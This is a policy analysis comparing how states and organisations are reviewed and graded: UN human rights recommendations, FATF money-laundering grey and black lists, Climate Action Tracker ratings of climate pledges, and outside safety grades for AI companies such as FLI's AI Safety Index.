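The reply has a weakness, though, because a friend that wants its recommendation accepted can ask for something the government already plans to do, perhaps after the two delegations have spoken privately. Terman and Voeten compared similar recommendations as far as their data allowed, but they had only three levels of severity and eight broad topics. Two demands for a change in the law can fall into the same category even when one is far harder to meet. Terman and Byun's finding makes this more of a worry, since friends who choose safe topics probably also choose the easier requests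 within a topic. We cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether friendly critics are more persuasive or better at guessing what a government will accept.

Criticism from rivals may even do harm. Terman's later book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, draws on survey experiments, case studies and data on many countries. It argues that rivals condemn readily but often provoke a counterproductive response, while friends are more effective but reluctant to condemn. University of Chicago News' *Why shaming other countries often backfires* concludes that governments shame one another most where it is least likely to work. This would be awkward for a peer review of AI in which the two main host states are rivals.

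The research also suggests that the American boycott deprived US arms customers of a critic they had some reason to listen to. Governments are somewhat more likely to accept criticism from their arms suppliers, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, stopped reviewing other states in January 2025.

### From acceptance to action

The broadest evidence on what governments do after a review comes from UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014), which followed up recommendations from the first round. It covered 165 countries, according to *The Universal Periodic Review* (2026), a book that tabulates such studies. Two and a half years after the reviews, governments had carried out 48% of the recommendations at least in part. The share was 55% for recommendations they had accepted and, according to a figure Terman and Voeten cite, 19% for the rest.

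Much of the gap between 55% and 19% could come from something other than the effect of making a public promise. Governments accept almost every recommendation that requires little of them, so the accepted ones were easier to carry out from the start, and some described policies already under way. UPR Info also counted partial action, so a government that set up a committee to consider a law could score as well as one that passed it. Nobody knows how many of these measures governments would have taken without a review.

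Acceptance is therefore a weak measure of change. A government can raise its acceptance rate by attracting milder recommendations, or accept a difficult one knowing that the next review is years away. A refusal doesn't always rule out change either. Malawi recently declined recommendations on the death penalty, abortion and marital rape, but stressed that these were not its final positions, according to UPR Info's *UPR adoptions 61st session HRC key highlights*. Some governments quietly act on advice they would not endorse in public.

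Accepting a recommendation has some use, because other states can ask about it at the next review and campaigners at home can quote the government's promise. For these reasons, Terman and Voeten regard acceptance as a meaningful sign of compliance, though they say their results cannot show whether the review improves human rights. A better test is possible because the UN drew lots to decide which countries went early in the first round. Researchers could compare those countries' laws and prison populations with those of countries that were still waiting.

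## Money-laundering reviews that grade countries and list them

A government that declines a recommendation in the UN's human rights review usually loses little. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also has governments review one another individually, but it grades each country and publishes a list of those that do badly and are slow to improve. Banks and their regulators read the list, so a bad review by other governments can cost a country money.

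The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries set up FATF in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from passing their profits through banks. It has since taken on the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should, among other things, make money laundering a crime, have banks check who their customers are, and find out who really owns a company. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to follow the Recommendations, as FATF members or through nine regional bodies, even though they are not a treaty. Private banks do most of the checking and governments supervise them, which may be why some proposals would certify national oversight of AI companies in the same way.

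### Fifty-one grades

Under the procedures FATF (2024) published for its current round, reviewers grade a country's laws separately from its results. They rate its laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations. They also rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether police investigate money laundering and courts convict people for it. FATF added the effectiveness grades in 2013 because a country could otherwise do well by passing laws that nobody enforced. It does not combine the 51 grades into a single score.

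The reviewers are mostly regulators, prosecutors and police officers from other countries. They study the laws first, then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials and banks. The government comments on their draft, and outside experts check it. FATF's members then discuss the draft at one of their three yearly plenary meetings and adopt the report by consensus. A government can dispute its grades at the plenary and sometimes gets one changed, but FATF publishes the report either way. The regional bodies review non-members the same way.

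### From a report to a list

A bad report does not put a country on the list at once. Under the rules of the fourth round of reviews, which produced most of the present list, a country came under closer monitoring if its report met any of these tests:

- It was only partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It had one of those two grades on at least three of six core Recommendations, which include making money laundering a crime and checking customers.
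- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- Its effectiveness was low on at least six outcomes.

The country then had a year to improve. If it did too little, FATF agreed an action plan with its government and the plenary added it to the list. The numbers therefore determined which countries FATF looked at, but member governments decided which ones to list. Iraq's evaluation report dates from November 2024, and FATF listed the country 19 months later, in June 2026, with a plan that calls for more prosecutions and better detection of informal money transfers, according to Shafaq News (2026).

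The fifth round began in 2024. FATF will now review each country every six years instead of about every ten, and countries will have three years to correct the problems identified in their reports before they automatically face further measures (FATF 2022). When choosing which countries to consider for listing, FATF now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in their financial sectors. It will normally leave out the least developed countries unless its members agree that they pose a significant risk.

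The grey list is for countries whose governments have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates, and the black list is for countries with serious failings that are not doing enough about them.

| Status | What FATF asks other states to do | Countries after the October 2026 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Nothing specific | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
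| Black list, extra checks | Have banks examine business with the country more closely | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Restrict business with the country | Iran, North Korea |

Regulators still pass the grey list on to banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) carries a US Treasury notice telling American financial institutions to consider FATF's stance on the listed countries when they review their policies. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to treat grey-listing as a risk, even though FATF does not call for extra checks.

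### Bulgaria and Vietnam

Bulgaria was removed from the grey list more than four years after a critical report on it. MONEYVAL, the regional body that covers much of Europe, adopted the report in May 2022. In October 2023 the Bulgarian government committed to an action plan, and FATF put the country on the list. Under the plan, Bulgaria had to supervise currency exchangers and postal money operators according to their risk, keep its register of company owners accurate, and prosecute more money laundering linked to large-scale corruption and organised crime. By June 2026 it had substantially completed these reforms, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). FATF normally then sends a team to check that reforms are under way and likely to last. It removed Bulgaria on 30 October.

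Credit rating agencies upgraded Bulgaria in July 2025, and it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 while still on the list. Listing evidently need not shut a country out of the financial system, at least when it has the European Union's support.

Vietnam has found the list harder to leave, though its government plainly wanted to. FATF added it in June 2023, and that October its deputy prime minister demanded "drastic measures" to get it off within two years, according to VietnamPlus' *Drastic measures needed to remove Vietnam from money laundering grey list*. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam was still listed three years later, when FATF put it on notice for slow reform.

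### Whether listing produces laws and moves money

The political scientist Julia Morse makes the best-known argument for the lists. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse attributes this to market enforcement, in which banks and investors punish a state that an international body has named. In a talk at UCLA, Morse said that banks respond to a listing with delays and extra costs, which lead to political pressure on the government.

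The finding that listed countries pass laws sooner is easier to accept than the explanation that pressure from banks makes them do so. A grey-listed government has promised FATF to pass certain laws, and FATF checks on it three times a year, so it might pass them sooner even if no bank reacted. Morse's evidence that banks react is a fall of about 15–16% in the money that foreign banks placed in listed countries between 2010 and 2015. But that estimate covers only ten listed countries, because economic data were missing for most of the others. A simpler calculation covering all 47 countries listed in the period gives a fall of less than 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

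Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used a larger sample and counted every kind of foreign investment. Their main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. A political crisis, for example, could both frighten investors and lead to a listing. To account for such factors, Kida and Paetzold assembled 2,842 variables from figures such as exchange rates, growth forecasts, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used a machine-learning method, double-selection lasso, to select the variables that best predicted either capital inflows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

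Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval roughly 4.6% to 10.5%), so a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% of quarterly GDP or slightly more.

That estimate is very large and may be too high. Kida and Paetzold measured the effect from three quarters before the listing to three quarters after. When they narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the estimate fell to 4.8%. Periods around a listing made up only about 0.7% of their data. They also found that money had begun to leave listed countries a few quarters before the announcement. Residents may have expected the listing, or worried about the same weak institutions that led to it.

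Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of a listing from the effect of what investors already knew. They found that, over the quarters around a listing, inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, at most about a third of the earlier estimate. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points at the date when FATF published its decision. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40–70% of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

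Data on payments also suggest a moderate effect. In a review of earlier research, Kida and Paetzold cite an analysis of messages on SWIFT, the network that banks use to arrange international payments. The number of payments sent to a country fell by 7–10% after FATF grey-listed it, but the number it sent abroad did not change consistently.

Another analysis, covering listings from 2010 to 2020, used a method designed for countries listed at different times and found no significant change in bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. But for bank lending, the margin of error ran from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the one Morse reported. Listing probably reduces the money coming into a typical developing country, but by much less than the most often quoted figure.

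### Being named and losing money

FATF publishes the list for everyone at once, so the effect of being named is hard to separate from the effect of the banks' response. The sudden drop that Lagarda and Verastegui found is some of the best evidence that banks respond to the list. A country's evaluation report is usually public for a year or more before FATF lists the country, so banks that cared only about the underlying problems would already have reacted.

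Some banks give FATF's lists little attention, however. Large banks screen their customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist companies, so they learn little more from seeing a country named. A group of large global banks has drawn up a standard questionnaire for checking other banks, and none of its 107 questions mentions FATF's lists.

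Naming a country can also work when banks are unlikely to leave it. In June 2014 FATF publicly criticised Japan for failing to pass laws it had promised, but did not put it on either list. Japan's parliament passed the main laws that November. Nobody seriously expected foreign banks to leave the world's third-largest economy, so Japan probably acted mainly out of embarrassment before other governments, though its officials may also have worried about what FATF would do next.

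Fear of losing money can change a government's behaviour even if the money never leaves. In Thailand and the Philippines, business groups pressed for new laws because they feared listing. The laws passed, although the fear may have been exaggerated. This would help explain why research finds clearer effects on legislation than on capital. It would also mean that part of the list's power depends on the belief that listing drives money away, which could weaken if governments saw several countries listed without harm.

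### Which countries get listed

FATF mostly lists poor and middle-income countries, while much of the world's laundered money passes through large financial centres. The grey list includes Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, where the state can barely perform basic functions. It has never included any of the 15 countries that founded FATF, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Luxembourg.

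Defenders can reply that FATF grades the quality of a country's defences, not how much dirty money gets through. Rich countries have more lawyers, regulators and police, so they tend to get better grades. This explains the pattern, but part of the objection still holds, because a small gap in the defences of London or New York can let through more money than a large one in Port-au-Prince. FATF has partly accepted the criticism by giving priority to richer countries in the new round. Some wealthy places have also been listed. Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are on the list now, and Monaco was on it from June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026) until October 2026. None of the three is among the world's main financial centres.

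The founders also wrote the standard by which FATF judges everyone else. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) discusses the criticism that the United States controls the organisation. Members do review one another, sometimes strictly. In 2000 FATF threatened to suspend Austria, one of the founders, over its anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. But FATF dealt with Austria as a member in difficulty, whereas countries outside the organisation had no vote on the rules or on their own listing.

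Governments can also use the process against their rivals. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from the Geneva policy institute GCSP, warns that member states are politicising the lists. In 2021 India's foreign minister claimed credit for keeping Pakistan on the grey list. He may have been boasting to party colleagues, since Pakistan had real failings and FATF removed it the following year. Still, his remark gave Pakistan a good reason to call the finding political.

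Another objection is that governments change their laws and little else. Nershi (2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the Recommendation to make money laundering a crime. But when researchers posed as suspicious customers, banks often failed to screen them as the law required, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. In the fourth round, FATF's own reviewers found major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing in 69% of the jurisdictions they assessed, according to White & Case's *The evolving threat of terrorist financing*. Some of those countries may have had few cases to prosecute.

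A grade can outlast the conduct that earned it, as happened in the United States. In 2016 reviewers rated the country non-compliant on finding out who owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and in March 2024 FATF raised the grade to largely compliant. A year later the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting. Reviewers are supposed to catch such changes through the effectiveness grades, which matter more in the new round, but they have to wait until the country's next review.

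### Russia, suspended but not listed

In June 2000, under an earlier system, FATF blacklisted Russia as one of 15 countries and territories that were not cooperating against money laundering. Russia had no proper money-laundering law at the time. It passed one in 2001, left the list in 2002 and became a FATF member in 2003. FATF was therefore able to list a nuclear-armed permanent member of the UN Security Council and get the law it wanted.

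After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia on 24 February 2023, saying the war violated the organisation's core principles. It was FATF's first suspension of any member. The suspension kept Russian officials out of meetings, but FATF did not ask banks to do anything. Ukraine has pressed FATF several times to blacklist Russia, without success. FATF decides by consensus, and China, India and other members that trade with Russia reportedly opposed blacklisting. Russian officials also reportedly warned India that a listing could endanger oil and arms deals.

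To some extent, this is probably a case of a powerful state escaping a list that weaker ones cannot. But Russia received fairly good grades in its last evaluation, in 2019, and was well clear of the numerical triggers. The case for blacklisting it rested on the war, its dealings with Iran and North Korea, and its evasion of sanctions. Members can nominate a country for such reasons, but they then have to agree on a political judgement without bad grades to support it. A powerful member whose grades did meet the triggers would be a clearer test of whether power protects a country from listing, but FATF has not yet had one among the very largest economies.

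FATF has grey-listed some fairly large members, including Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. Both belong to the G20, and both stayed in FATF and carried out their action plans. Membership did not keep them off the list, but they had less determined allies than Russia and less oil to withhold.

Blacklisting Russia would have had an uncertain effect. Western sanctions had already cut most large Russian banks off from Western finance, so any further damage would have had to come from banks in countries such as China, India and Turkey. At least two of those governments had reason not to encourage it.

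### Why states submit to the review

FATF can name countries that refuse to take part. Under its rules, a jurisdiction can come under closer monitoring just for refusing to join a regional body or to let that body publish an evaluation. North Korea is on the black list even though it has not agreed to an action plan. By contrast, a government that skips its UN human rights review receives no recommendations.

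Refusing to be evaluated also harms a country in other ways. A bank in Nepal that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account with a larger foreign bank, which has to satisfy its own regulators that Nepal is an acceptable risk. A published evaluation, even an unfavourable one, helps the foreign bank judge that risk. The IMF and the World Bank also recognise FATF's standard and use its findings when they assess countries' financial systems, so a government that rejected FATF would face the same questions from them.

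Countries benefit from membership because they help write the rules, send experts to review other countries and vote on who goes on the list. The American government has left the Paris Agreement and boycotts the human rights review, but it still passes FATF's decisions on to its banks. It has good reason to value FATF, which makes foreign banks follow rules similar to those American banks already follow, and it has never been on the list. Its participation is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a review that might list it.

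## Outside ratings of climate pledges and AI developers

FATF can grade countries because its members wrote a standard for doing so. The Paris parties have not agreed on a standard for judging a single country's pledge, and they barred their stocktake from focusing on any individual party, so private organisations do the grading. These organisations don't need permission from governments, which in turn don't have to respond to them. Similar groups in AI mostly grade companies rather than countries.

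### How the Climate Action Tracker rates a country

Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, run the Climate Action Tracker. They measure a country against what it could do within its own borders if the world cut emissions as cheaply as possible, and against its fair share of the global effort.

Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways* explains how staff derive the first benchmark, the modelled domestic pathway. They start with scenarios from the IPCC's collection, for which researchers used economic models to find the cheapest worldwide combination of emission cuts for a given amount of warming. They discard scenarios that rely on implausible amounts of tree planting, or of burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The scenarios give emissions only for large world regions, so staff divide each region's emissions among its countries.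 For most sectors, they assume every country's emissions per dollar of output will converge on the regional figure by 2100. They then use the median result for each country as the boundary for each level of warming.

The second benchmark covers fairness, because the cheapest place to cut a tonne of carbon dioxide may be a poor country that cannot afford to do it. Researchers have published many ways of dividing the effort, based on past emissions, ability to pay, equal emissions per person and other principles. Together these give each country a range of emissions that could be considered fair.

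Every country can prefer the generous end of its own range, and total emissions can then be too high. Suppose two countries can emit 100 units between them if warming is to stay below 1.5°C. In published studies, the first country's fair share ranges from 30 to 60 units and the second's from 40 to 70. They would emit 130 units if each took its maximum, but 100 if each took the middle of its range. The Tracker sets its boundaries so that a given amount of warming would result if every country kept to its allowance. A country can therefore get a poor rating for a pledge that is fair according to some published study.

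Staff use five categories, each with a temperature attached, except that they give no temperature for a country's overall rating.

| Rating | Warming if every country made a similar effort |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | 1.5°C |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

According to Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology*, staff rate targets and policies separately, because a government can promise a lot and do little. They compare the targets in a country's NDC with both the modelled pathway and the country's fair share, then average the two ratings. They compare current policies with the modelled pathway for rich countries, and usually with the fair share for countries likely to need help from abroad. The money rich countries give to others also counts.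 Staff then average the ratings for targets and policies, and if the result falls between two categories, they choose the worse one. Promises to reach net zero around mid-century do not affect the overall rating.

### China's rating, step by step

Climate Action Tracker's *China*, which uses data up to September 2026, puts the country's emissions at 15.6 billion tonnes in 2025, which may be their peak. China has pledged to cut emissions by 7–10% from the peak by 2035, and Climate Action Tracker calculates that this would leave them at 14.4 billion tonnes. It expects existing policies to bring emissions to between 12.0 and 14.9 billion tonnes by then, so China may meet its target without further action.

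Staff rate both China's policies and its NDC as insufficient compared with its fair share, and the NDC as highly insufficient compared with the modelled pathway. The overall rating is highly insufficient, even though two of the three parts are rated better than that. If the categories are numbered from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, the two NDC ratings, 3 and 2, average 2.5. Averaging that with the 3 for policies gives 2.75, which is closer to insufficient (3), but the rule about choosing the poorer category lowers the overall rating to highly insufficient (2).

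A different fair-share rule could change two of the three parts. China would benefit from a rule that counted emissions since the nineteenth century, because it industrialised late. It would do worse under a rule that gave everyone an equal allowance, because it now emits about 11 tonnes per person, well above the world average. The table shows what would happen if a new rule moved both fair-share ratings by one category.

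| Part of the rating | Published | Kinder rule | Harsher rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies against fair share | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| NDC against fair share | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| NDC against modelled pathway | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Combined average | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Overall rating | Highly insufficient | Insufficient | Highly insufficient |

Ratings also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Until 2021 the Tracker rated only targets, and only against fair shares. On that basis, China would be rated "Insufficient" today. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) says the approach changed because many fairness calculations allowed some countries to keep emitting at high levels, and after years of rising emissions the world could no longer stay below 1.5°C if they did.

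India has the same overall rating and three part-ratings as China. Yet it is on course to emit only about 3 tonnes per person in 2030, and its emissions are still rising while China's may have begun to fall. Climate Action Tracker's *India* places the country's target at the "least stringent end" of what could count as fair. A reviewer who used only the rule most favorable to India would probably pass it.

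### Dividing the effort without an agreed rule

A government with a bad rating can object that countries never agreed on how to divide the effort. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort*, which describes the Tracker's earlier method, acknowledges that there are no agreed guidelines on what a fair contribution would be. According to NewClimate Institute, the Tracker's staff respond to this objection by placing each country's pledge within the full range of academic views on fairness instead of adopting any one of them.

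This is easier to defend than choosing a favourite formula, but any method of picking a point within each country's range is also a rule for dividing the effort, and governments haven't agreed to that one either. The range also depends on which studies researchers have published. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025), an article in *Nature Climate Change*, lists further choices behind any fair target, including how far warming may temporarily exceed the limit and how fast economies are assumed to grow.

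Other raters reach quite different results. The CVF-V20, a group of countries especially vulnerable to climate change, has assessed every country's NDC using a single equity framework. Its *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown* concludes that most parties to the Paris Agreement are doing their fair share. The Indian think tank CEEW instead measured countries against their own promises. Its *10 yrs after Paris, wealthy climate blocs off track* (2026) found that the European Union and two other groups of mostly rich countries would together emit 9% more than their 2030 targets allow, while Brazil, South Africa, India and China were closer to theirs. That comparison favours countries that promised little, because a weak target is easier to meet.

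A government can therefore often find a rating it likes. The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI), another private rating, ranks China 54th, among the very low performers, but CCPI's *China* also gives the country a high rating for climate policy. China could quote only the policy rating.

### Whether governments respond

There seems to be no well-documented case of a government changing course because Climate Action Tracker marked it down. The Tracker's *EU slipping on action amid climate breakdown, aided by Germany* (2026) reports that few major emitters' ratings had improved and that Brazil's had dropped a category.

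An improvement in a country's rating would not show that the rating influenced its government either, because a government that adopts good policies for its own reasons also gets a better rating. China's emissions may be falling mainly because it makes solar panels and electric cars so cheaply. Electric vehicles made up two-thirds of its new car sales in September 2026. A useful test would need evidence from inside governments, such as ministers citing a rating when they proposed a stronger target.

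The ratings may have more effect through courts, where judges can hold governments to account. Six young people from Portugal relied on the Tracker's work when they sued more than 30 European states over climate change. The European Court of Human Rights ruled the case inadmissible in April 2024, so it did not decide whether those states were doing enough. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States’ Mitigation Obligations*, argued that the Tracker's equity tool was the best available way to divide the global effort when determining states' obligations. The International Court of Justice has since held that a country's NDC must meet a legal standard, but it gave no formula for applying that standard, so judges may need such a tool.

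### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes one of the best-known sets of grades for AI companies. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
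| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for finding and controlling severe risks | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling future systems | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection of whistleblowers | B |
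| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | B+ |

FLI's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose. FLI averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

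| Company | Overall grade | Score, out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

FLI seems to round down, as the Tracker does. Anthropic's score is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and xAI's is just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. The scores are therefore more informative than the letters, but small differences between scores, such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, mean little.

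The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, but the index also directly rewards companies for answering, since doing so is one of its indicators. And reviewers can't easily give credit for a safety test that a company has kept secret.

The reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model could help someone cause serious harm. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause.

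### How the companies responded

Mistral, the French company that came last, objected to the method. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can run and modify the models. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises this approach, which lets customers add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about who controls the finished product, but the index also marked it down for publishing no safety framework, and a company can publish one whether or not it releases its weights.

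Most replies have been less substantial. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that, after the previous edition, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advanced and OpenAI said it tests its models rigorously. xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Five other companies did not respond to Kachwala's requests for comment.

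Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half had taken part, after little initial interest. Participation rose in the early editions but may have levelled off. Five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*), and five of nine did in 2026. For the first time since the index began, xAI, which had received a D in December, did not answer.

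Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The grades may have encouraged this, but new laws in the European Union and several American states were also about to require more disclosure, and FLI links the companies' recent frameworks to those deadlines. The new laws gave companies less reason to keep their pledges to pause, and the four highest-ranked companies weakened those pledges while FLI was grading them.

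### Counting kept promises

An outside group can rate a company more easily when the company has promised to do something specific by a set date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed the companies that had signed, and was last updated three days before the deadline.

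The Seoul Commitment Tracker, run by the American watchdog group The Midas Project, found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) also graded the companies, giving Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six others an F. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that had not fully met the commitments.

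METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the frameworks but does not grade them. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments and 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as frameworks.

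Meta and xAI eventually published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none when FLI collected its evidence in June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. Z.ai had answered FLI's survey, so it was not ignoring outside raters altogether. A published framework is weak evidence of safe conduct, because a company can meet the commitment with a vague one. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds even among the companies that had met it.

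### Scores for countries

Several organisations score governments on AI, but they mostly measure how well a country is prepared to develop, use and regulate it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published an index in February 2026 that it describes as a measure of national AI capabilities and of progress in carrying out its 2019 recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The index covers the recommendation's five areas of national policy, which include investing in research, building skills and international cooperation. A government could raise its score by paying for more computing power and training more engineers, but neither would make a dangerous model safer.

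The AGILE Index, from a Chinese group led by the AI researcher Yi Zeng, gives more attention to governance. It scores countries on their level of AI development, the conditions they govern in, their laws and other instruments, and how effective these are. It also uses the number of recorded AI incidents to gauge a country's exposure to risk. But these counts depend on how much people use AI and how freely the press reports on it, and they don't reflect the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Zeng has also helped grade companies as a member of FLI's panel.

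A third index does cover some government conduct. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the index found credible evidence of governments misusing AI in 35 of the 135 countries it covers. Official AI reports have avoided country-specific judgements of this kind, though these concern surveillance and similar abuses more than the risks of frontier models.

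None of these indexes establishes how well the United States or China handles severe risks from the companies it hosts. Doing so would mean judging particular decisions, which is much harder than counting laws and strategies and offends more governments. In June 2026, for instance, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. A reviewer would have to decide whether the order was justified and timely, and whether officials would treat another company the same way.

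Grades for companies contain some indirect information about states. FLI gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the rules they operate under. But a reader cannot separate the government's contribution from the company's. The United States is even harder to judge this way because American companies' grades range from C+ to F.

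### Independence, evidence and replies

The Tracker and FLI are independent of the parties they grade, but they want something from them. The Tracker wants governments to cut emissions, and Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* promises to call out governments that do not plan to submit 2035 targets. However, the Paris parties endorsed the temperature goal the Tracker measures them against, and outsiders can check many of its calculations.

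FLI is more exposed to a charge of bias. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it can be done safely. FLI organised that statement, so it is grading companies partly on their support for its own campaign, though one indicator can't account for the low grades on its own. Axios also notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. A panel with more varied views might have graded differently, and outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed because the individual grades are confidential.

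The larger difference is in the evidence available to the raters. Governments publish energy statistics and emissions inventories, and UN experts review many of them. The Tracker can use this data even when a government doesn't cooperate, although its projections of China's 2035 emissions still differ by 2.9 billion tonnes, almost a fifth of the country's current emissions. AI companies hold most of the evidence about themselves. FLI acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess how well they protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose this information.

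FLI's voluntary survey fills some of the gaps. OpenAI was the only company to reveal how outside testing relates to its own use of new models. It said that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using a model widely for some time. The disclosure was useful and unflattering to OpenAI.

Governments and companies can't appeal against their grades, and they don't automatically lose money because of them, as a country on FATF's grey list may. A government can strengthen its target within months, but it may need years to close coal plants and replace them. A company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy in weeks, which makes it easier to improve but also easier to appear to improve without changing its practices.

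A company with a bad grade can also stop answering questions, as xAI did. A government that withdraws from the Paris Agreement will probably still appear in the Tracker's ratings, because energy statistics cover its power stations and cars. There is no comparable public record of what happens inside an AI company.

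## What the cases show about participation and pressure

Reviews that name states also differ from anonymous ones in who writes them and what happens afterwards. The table compares the main cases.

| Review | Subject | Content | Author | Consequence | Participation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris stocktake | All parties | Judgement that the world is off track | Governments, by consensus | Parties must take it into account | United States left twice; over two dozen parties 21 months late with NDCs | Most early filers said it informed their NDCs; total still far too weak |
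| Biodiversity review | All parties | Judgement that the world will miss its targets | Governments, by consensus | Parties may take it into account | More than 70% of parties reported | Too early to measure |
| Paris expert reviews | One party | Gaps in reports, progress towards its own NDC | Technical experts | Recommendations | 140 first reports filed | None established |
| WTO trade policy reviews | One member | Description of policies, members' concerns | Secretariat and other members | None | 153 of 164 members reviewed by 2016; American reviews late | No average effect on exports |
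| IMF consultations | One member | Judgement of economic policy | Staff and Executive Board | Advice | China held up its review for about two years | None established |
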